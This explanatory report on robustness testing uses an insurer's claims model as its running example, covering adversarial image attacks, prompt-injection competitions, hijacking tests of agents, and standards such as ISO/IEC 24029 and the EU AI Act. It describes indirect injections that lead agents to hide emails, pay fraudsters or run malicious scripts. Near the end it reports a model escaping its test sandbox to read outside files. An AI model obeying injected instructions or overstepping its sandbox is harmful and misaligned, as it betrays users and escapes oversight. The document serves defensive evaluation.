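The unaltered photo is within ε of itself, so robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered photos, which researchers call clean accuracy. If the model gets 940 of 1,000 photos right and the fraudster could change the model's answer on 300 of those, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 64%.

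The same idea works for other predictive models. For a model that estimates repair costs, the testers could count a photo as a failure if a permitted change moves the estimate by more than $100. For the claims model, the testers might permit changes of up to five replaced words.

The definition is hard to test because it covers "every z". Even a tiny photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 values. Nobody can try all the combinations, so testers either search for a failure or try to prove that none exists.

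### Searching for a failure

Searching for altered inputs that fool a model gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If an attack makes the model misclassify 300 photos, at least 300 are vulnerable, and a better attack might reveal more.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it roughly as follows:

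1. Start at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the loss, a number that rises as the model moves away from the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for each number in the photo whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull back any number that has gone past the limit. This is the "projection".
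6. Repeat many times, then check whether the label has changed.

For an ℓ∞ limit, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ))

where α is the step size and P is the pull-back. Suppose a number starts at 100, the limit is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the number goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays there.

PGD can fail to find a harmful change that exists. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the usual loss. When a model is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided one such model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, and PGD then estimated its robustness much more accurately.

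AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The second does the same but aims at particular wrong labels, using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients. The model counts as robust on a photo only if all four attacks fail.

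Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. Researchers still commonly regard AutoAttack as the most reliable benchmark of this kind, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

A small demonstration in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows how much the result depends on the attack. One model classified 92% of 50 unaltered photos correctly. Its robust accuracy was 58% when measured with PGD, but the first attack in AutoAttack lowered that to 54% and the second to 52%.

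### Proving that no failure exists

A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If testers can prove that no allowed alteration makes the model wrong on 450 of 1,000 photos, and an attack fails on 640, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 64%.

Sometimes testers can check every altered input an attacker could produce. Suppose a claim has 200 words, each with ten acceptable substitutes, and the attacker may replace two. That gives about two million versions, which a computer could run through the claims model. With five replacements there are about 250 trillion, too many to check in practice.

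*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact mathematical method for certifying robustness had worked on neural networks beyond a moderate size. Faster methods sometimes fail to certify a photo that is safe.

Cohen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which does not require analysing the network itself. They add random noise to a photo many times, have the original classifier label each noisy copy, and return the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). A small change to the photo shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the most common label usually stays the same.

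Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "repairable" and 10% "write-off", and the fraudster moves the photo in some direction. The share of "write-off" copies grows fastest if they all lie in that direction, beyond a flat boundary, so this is the worst case. In a normal distribution, 10% of the total lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary is 1.28σ from the photo. Moving the photo that far centres the cloud on the boundary, and half the copies get each label. Any smaller move leaves "repairable" in the majority, so with σ = 0.5, the safe distance is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

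The general formula gives the radius R within which the label can't change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability of the most common label, pB is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The example becomes

R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

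This is an ℓ2 distance, so the fraudster could change one number by about 163 levels, or 1,000 numbers by about 5 levels each, without changing the label.

Cohen and colleagues estimate pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each photo and use a cautious lower limit, so the chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius much above 4σ, because a finite sample can't prove that pA is 1, just as 300 tests without a miss don't prove a miss rate of zero.

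More noise allows a larger radius but hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. The best model for a radius of 3.0 had 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the insurer would have to use that version and run it on many noisy copies of every photo. It also covers only changes within the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that got round certified defences. The attack doesn't disprove the theorem, because a picture can look unchanged to a person and still be far outside the certified radius.

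### Defences that passed their own tests

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all meant to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Some passed the image through a clean-up step with no usable gradient, and others added randomness, so the gradient changed direction each time. Standard attacks failed because they follow the gradient, but altered inputs that could fool the models still existed.

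The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. Where a clean-up step blocked the gradient, they ran the step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the photo unchanged. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. One of the two other defences, from Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy. It used adversarial training, which teaches the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training.

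Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has failed to find the real weaknesses. A reviewer at the insurer could check for these without inventing a new attack:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't increase the attack's success.
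- An attacker who may change the photo without any limit still sometimes fails.

In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advised researchers to design attacks for the particular defence being tested, because existing attacks with default settings were not enough. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with such a test. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen from leading conferences and defeated every one without needing new technical tools, although almost all had already been tested with adapted attacks. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without changing it enough to suit the new one.

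Adapted attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they could not be. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that searches through combinations of known techniques. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. However, it can only combine the techniques it has, and a new defence may require a different one.

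A standard that named a fixed set of attacks would establish only whether a model resists those attacks, and developers could tune their defences to the set, even unintentionally. A fixed set is still useful as a minimum test, which is how Croce and Hein recommend using AutoAttack. A standard could also require someone who knows the whole defence to spend a stated amount of time trying to break it, and require the developer to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone found.

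### Current results on RobustBench

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adapted attacks. To make the standard test more reliable, its organisers only admit models that have usable gradients, don't use randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop when classifying a photo. The insurer's claims system would fail the first requirement because of the software that turns scans into text. If PGD failed against that system, the scanning software might just be blocking the gradient.

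The table gives the best results in the RobustBench repository. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), shows how much clean accuracy defended models lose on average compared with undefended models of the same design.

| Dataset | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 categories) | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
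| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 categories) | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

An undefended model classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly, but none when the photos are altered by up to ε = 8/255. With the best defence, a model still gets about a quarter of them wrong. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's July 2026 analysis dated from 2024.

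Reported robust accuracy can differ for the same model. Bunzel gives MeanSparse 75.28% under AutoAttack and ranks it first on CIFAR-10, while Croce and colleagues list it second at 73.10%. The leaderboard's organisers want to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so the lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack.

Whether a defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it lowers the insurer's accuracy on clean photos from 96% to 88% and raises accuracy on attacked photos from 0% to 53%. If every mistake costs the same, the defence saves money only when attackers submit more than about 13% of photos. If a successful attack costs 25 times as much as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness should always report the accuracy of a comparable undefended model, which the insurer needs for this calculation.

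### Whether small pixel changes matter

Real attackers, like the New Jersey man who used wigs, rarely seem to make such carefully calculated changes. A claimant who wants a bigger payout could photograph a different car instead.

A model that resists small changes to its inputs doesn't always resist other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four models on CIFAR-10 photos with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model got 74.4% right, while the three trained to resist ℓ∞ changes got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since this training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. But an insurer whose claimants photograph their cars in bad weather could end up with a worse model if it chose the one with the highest robust accuracy.

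Defenders of these tests reply that a precise limit makes results comparable. If two laboratories both limit ℓ∞ changes to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they can compare their models, and a third can check the results. Tests against "realistic fraud" would not be comparable, because each tester would imagine different frauds. A model that fails within a tiny limit will also fail against an attacker who may make larger changes.

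The reply gives a convincing reason to state a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be about pixels. Robust accuracy can be defined for any clearly described set of changes. The insurer could allow cropping up to 10% of the photo, blurring it up to a stated strength and resaving it at lower quality, then report robust accuracy for each. Using several limits is also safer than using one. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several kinds of limit and found worst-case failures that a single limit would have hidden. Prompt injection doesn't fit this scheme well, because an attacker can add any text.

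### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC have a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. None of them sets a pass mark.

**Part 1**, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of existing methods in three groups, according to the contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). Statistical methods compare a model's performance on different sets of data. Formal methods try to prove that its output stays stable. Empirical methods include field trials, examining results afterwards, and benchmarking. CEN and CENELEC adopted the report for Europe in December 2023.

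**Part 2**, which ISO (2023) published as a full standard, covers formal methods. The user describes the model mathematically, states a requirement, and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The draft (ISO, 2022) describes four properties a user might examine: whether the output stays the same when the input changes, how much it varies, which inputs influence it, and whether a network that controls a system can bring about a particular state. Users choose the range of inputs and how much change to accept.

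The draft also warns that most proofs are local. The insurer might prove that its classifier gives one photo the same label at any rotation up to 5 degrees, but that proof wouldn't cover the next claimant's photo.

**Part 3**, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and voting on it closed in April 2026. Its main contribution is to require users to set a failure-rate threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing (ISO, 2025). A model counts as robust in a particular respect if its failure rate is below that threshold. Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF has no such requirement.

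Some of the draft's examples would suit the insurer's claims model. Testers can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a text, and check whether the output changes. The draft also recommends reassessing a model when it moves to different hardware or uses less precise arithmetic, as the insurer's might to save money.

The part on deliberate attacks is much weaker. The draft says only that users can measure the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, with methods such as PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step, so it can miss changes that PGD would find. The insurer could choose FGSM, accept a 40% failure rate, write a justification and still conform. An assessor could question the justification, but the draft doesn't require the insurer to adapt the attack to its own defences.

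### NIST's Dioptra

NIST has a free tool, Dioptra, for running such tests. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that it came out on 26 July 2024 after two years as an early test version, and that it supports the Measure function of the AI RMF. Pillsbury's *AI Testing* explains that Dioptra helps users find out which attacks reduce a model's performance and by how much.

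*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner et al., 2021) describes Dioptra as modular, so users can easily swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences. The insurer could keep its car photos and classifier fixed and replace PGD with a stronger attack, then keep the attack fixed and compare the classifier with a defended version. If it changed the attack and the classifier together, it wouldn't know which had caused the difference. Testers could also add their own attack, adapted to the insurer's defence. They would still have to design that attack, and the insurer would have to decide how much an attacker may change and how many failures it can accept.

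## How language models and agents are tested against attackers

Robust accuracy depends on a stated limit to the attacker's changes and a known correct label. Text has no such natural limit. A claimant can add any sentence, in any language, anywhere in a 40-page file, and one added word may matter more than an added page. If a model writes text instead of choosing a label, there is often no single correct answer either, so somebody has to judge whether the output is harmful. Attackers can also repeat an instruction that failed, and it may work the next time because language models often choose their words partly at random.

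An agent gives an attacker more targets. For example, a claims model that could also send emails and issue payments might pay a fraudster and then email the adjuster that the payment was legitimate.

### What a test consists of

Testers of language models mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the scenario (what the model is doing and where the attacker's text enters), the goal, what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, and who or what judges the result.

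*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and government institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark another email, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of its summary. The attacker sees the whole conversation beforehand and knows which action to cause. A program checks whether the assistant took that action. A language model then scores the assistant's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it conceals the attack, and every score has to be above 7 for the attack to count.

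The conditions on the reply lower the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also met the conditions, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate is 0.5%, and the same arithmetic suggests it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an insurer that pays claims automatically, because it loses the money whether or not the model's summary mentions the injection.

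The rate also depends on what testers count as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by only the submitted attempts would give 12.8%.

### The hijacking tests of January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, studied what happens when testers write new attacks for a particular model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Hijacking" here means indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

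The team used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data that contains an attacker's instructions. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded against the model only 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on held-back tasks, so they couldn't fit the attacks to the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

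An organisation that ran only the standard attacks would have reported an 11% hijack rate for a model that a determined team could hijack most of the time. Standard attacks also understate the vulnerability of image classifiers, but attackers have more room to invent new attacks with text.

CAISI also found that attack success rates varied widely by task. The average was 57% across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. An average can therefore look alarming because attacks that send harmless emails often succeed, or reassuring because the most destructive task is hard to complete. CAISI singles out downloading and running a malicious script as a task with both a high success rate and serious consequences.

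### How retries change the result

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 1% per try, 100 tries succeed at least once 63% of the time.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
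| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 tries below 5%, the insurer would need to keep the success rate per try below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent, as is often the case in practice. When CAISI repeated each attack on its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With *p* = 57%, the formula gives practically 100%, because it ignores that 57% is an average over easy and hard tasks. Repetition quickly raises the success rate on easy tasks to nearly 100% but does little for tasks where attacks almost never succeed.

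The insurer could see the same thing if an attack works 10% of the time on glass damage claims, which make up a tenth of its total, and never on other claims. The average success rate is then 1%. A fraudster who picks one claim at random and resubmits it 100 times has about a 10% chance of success, not the 63% expected if the rate were 1% for every claim. But a fraudster who has noticed the pattern will submit glass damage every time and almost certainly succeed. The insurer should therefore report success rates for each type of claim, after one try and after many.

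The insurer partly controls *k*. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance that an investigator finds the hidden text and the insurer bars the fraudster. Even with unlimited attempts, the fraudster has only about a 5% chance (1 in 21) of succeeding before getting caught. Catching failed attempts can help as much as making the model much harder to fool.

Measuring how much an attack costs is another way to account for retries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A fraud team could use a similar measure. Few people would spend $20,000 to get one $5,000 claim through, but they might if the same attack worked on the next fifty claims.

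### What the public competitions found

Competitions let many people attack the same models, so the results depend less on the skill of one team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and caused more than 62,000 rule violations. Every model failed at least once on every harmful behaviour.

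Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The insurer has more reason to worry about indirect attacks, because its claimants can reach the model only through their documents.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks caused violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate rose to nearly 100% for most models.

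In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people attacked 13 newer models and succeeded at least once against each, but the models' resistance varied widely. Participants defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that buyers could use such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent.

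Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation or know which tools an agent has. This is reasonable with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but the rates are also lowered by the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A criminal who buys a working attack could therefore expect about that success rate rather than 0.5%.

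Test results also depend on which attacks are used. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models can therefore overestimate how secure a strong model is. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which is a risk for an insurer whose model shares its training methods with many others.

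The attacker and the agent each got only one turn in this competition. Cisco (2026) compared single messages with longer conversations and found that the difference in attack success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for one model to +55 for another. A company with a claims chatbot would need to test longer conversations separately.

Gray Swan has repeated its competition, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. A newer three-week contest offers prizes for successful attacks on complete commercial agents. Testing complete agents is closer to real use, because the software around a model may block an attack that works on the model alone, or introduce new vulnerabilities.

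### What developers report in 2026

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards. The tests differ in setting, attacks and number of attempts, so the figures below are more useful for comparing results within a test than for ranking models.

| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
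| | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Opus 4.6. The retry formula predicts that a 17.8% attack success rate on one attempt would rise to 86% after ten, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200. In some scenarios, the attacks evidently failed however often the testers tried. The contrast with coding matters more to a buyer, because the same model went from almost no resistance to complete resistance when its setting changed.

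Resistance has improved since then. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, single attacks from the 2025 competition's benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in this area were in prompt injection robustness. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder, another technology news site.

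The 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 is for 15 attempts per scenario. If each scenario has a fixed chance of success, attackers would succeed in between 2% and 13% of scenarios with 100 attempts at each, depending on how unequal those chances are. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but that doesn't prove immunity. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3%.

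Other testers can still find weaknesses where an established test finds few. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models in business workflows, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company and benefits from finding problems, but it judges success by fixed rules instead of using an AI judge, which leaves less room to count doubtful attacks as successes.

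### How far to trust an automated judge

People can't read 270,000 attempts, so most large tests rely on programs to judge the results. A fixed rule works well if success means a specific action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Such a rule decided at least part of the result in 39 of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe. They used a language model to judge whether a reply misleads the user, which is harder to reduce to a rule. They chose the model's pass mark of 7 based on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

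Testers often describe a judge by how often it agrees with people, but this can be misleading when attacks rarely succeed. If 100 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, a judge that labeled every attempt a failure would agree with people 99% of the time. A judge that correctly labeled 95% of the successes and 95% of the failures would count 95 real successes and 495 false ones. It would report a success rate of 5.9% instead of 1%, and 84% of the successes it counted would be mistakes.

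Testers can partly correct for this if people check a sample of the verdicts. If the judge accepts a share *s* of real successes and a share *f* of failures, then:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%. The correction is sensitive to small changes in *f*: if *f* were 5.5%, the true rate would be only about 0.4%. Testers therefore need to measure both shares carefully on their own attacks, because a single agreement figure from someone else's benchmark isn't enough.

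In the 2025 competition, AI systems gave the first verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts at government institutes. Appeals work well for finding successful attacks that the AI judge missed, but are much less likely to find failed attacks that it counted as successes. Participants won prizes for successful attacks, so they had no reason to appeal against a verdict in their favour. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to select attacks for their benchmark, which may have removed some of those false successes.

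People should check a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts. If they read 300 rejected attempts and find no missed successes, up to 1% of all rejected attempts could be successes. If the reported success rate is 1%, counting those missed successes could double it.

### What the guidance tells a tester

MITRE's ATLAS is most useful at the planning stage. It sorts attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each step, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and links them to countermeasures and real cases. An insurer could use it to find attacks its team had not considered. Because ATLAS is a catalogue, it doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make or what success rate is acceptable.

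According to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 of the guide came out in November 2025 and has 32 tests covering four layers: applications, models, data and infrastructure. It has separate tests for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and the limits on what an agent may do. The insurer could start with the tests for indirect injection, poisoning during fine-tuning and membership inference, and leave others, such as the test for toxic output, until its model writes to customers.

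MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, specifies more exactly what to report. Its draft benchmark, version 0.5, covers jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model past its restrictions on harmful output. The tester measures how safely a model answers ordinary harmful requests, then repeats the measurement with publicly known jailbreak attacks. The tester reports the difference, called the "Resilience Gap", overall and for each type of hazard. All 39 models that MLCommons tested answered less safely under attack.

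Comparing a model with itself is useful because it separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary faults. But publicly known attacks give only a minimum test, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also leaves out the models' names, so buyers can't use its results to choose one. A good jailbreak score would be weak evidence for the insurer anyway, because someone attacking the insurer wants a payment rather than a harmful answer.

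ISO/IEC is developing an international technical specification for red-teaming, TS 42119-7, which became a formal project in April 2025. It is meant to cover terms, objectives, attack routes, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, consistent with the existing ISO/IEC 29119 series on software testing. A proposed Part 8, also a technical specification, would apply red-teaming and other methods to systems that answer text prompts, and would cover how testers interpret and document results. If the two specifications require testers to state the attack budget, they will fill a gap in the AI RMF.

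### A test for the insurer

The insurer's main worry is a claim document with hidden instructions that send the claim to quick payment. A program can read the model's choice from a log, so this test needs no AI judge. The insurer could set it up as follows:

1. Collect 600 fraudulent claims that the model currently sends to investigators. Claims that it already pays would count as successful attacks even if the hidden text had no effect.
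2. Give the testers 300 of these to develop attacks on, and keep the other 300 for the final measurement.
3. Let the testers see what a real fraudster could see, namely the original open-weight model, the claim forms and the queue each claim ends up in. Give a second team the fine-tuned weights as well, in case they leak.
4. Fix the budget in advance, for example four testers, two weeks and 5,000 submissions.
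5. Send every document through the same scanning software as live claims.
6. Pick the attack that worked best in development and try it once on each of the 300 held-back claims.
7. Run 1,000 honest claims through the same version of the system.

The last step prevents the insurer from passing with a model that sends everyone to an investigator. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a free version of the framework that CAISI used, likewise measures both useful work and resistance to attack. If the insurer later gives the model tools, it could adapt AgentDojo, but it would also need simulated payments and an isolated computer. In external tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

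Before the test starts, an executive outside the project should sign the rule for stopping deployment. One sensible rule is that if a single attack succeeds on the 300 held-back claims, the model goes back to its developers, who should repair it and test it on fresh claims.

If the attack fails on all 300 claims, the insurer can report that it probably works on fewer than 1% of similar claims, and that four competent people with a stated budget found no better attack. The result doesn't show whether a fifth tester with a new idea would succeed, so the insurer shouldn't conclude that injection is impossible.

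It also doesn't rule out success by a persistent fraudster, because a success rate just under 1% per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To show that this chance is below 5%, the insurer would need about 5,800 independent tests without a success, which is probably more fraudulent claims than it has. The insurer would do better to limit what repeated attempts can achieve, for instance by barring claimants whose documents contain hidden instructions. A fraudster with many stolen identities could evade the ban, but a daily limit on automatic payments would still apply.

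## How voluntary standards become binding

NIST guidance does not require a private insurer to run adversarial tests on its claims model before using it. A law that leaves the details to standards can impose that duty, as can a customer who demands a certificate. Some American states have instead offered companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework.

### What the EU AI Act requires

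Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that act as safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

**Article 10** covers data governance. The provider's data management practices must cover how it collects, labels and cleans data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The provider must also look for biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

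The Act doesn't expressly ban data of unknown origin. But a provider in the insurer's position, with 9,000 of its 40,000 documents from a defunct broker, would find it hard to show that it had properly managed the origin of those 9,000.

**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must cope with errors and faults and resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but a claimant who hides instructions in a document is trying to alter the system's outputs.

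The EU AI Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. Researchers use the word for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 of the Act puts accidental faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A provider looking for rules on adversarial examples therefore needs the cybersecurity standard.

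Neither article specifies a number. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer by requiring providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. A provider would therefore need something like the insurer's signed rule for stopping deployment, though it would choose the figure itself.

The insurer's claims model is probably not high-risk, because it sorts car and household claims, and the insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. If the insurer used its archive to train a model that sets health premiums, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if only its own staff used the model.

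The insurer would have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

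### How a standard gains legal effect

A European standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the law. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission noted in its request for the standards.

If the insurer had followed a cited cybersecurity standard, a regulator questioning the security of its health-pricing model would presume that the model met the requirements the standard covered, and would need evidence to show otherwise. The standard matters even more because providers of most Annex III systems, including those for insurance pricing, assess their own conformity without an outside body.

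So far the presumption covers little of this. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, concerns the provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. The documents closest to Articles 10 and 15 are still drafts or new projects:

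| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229, Part 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
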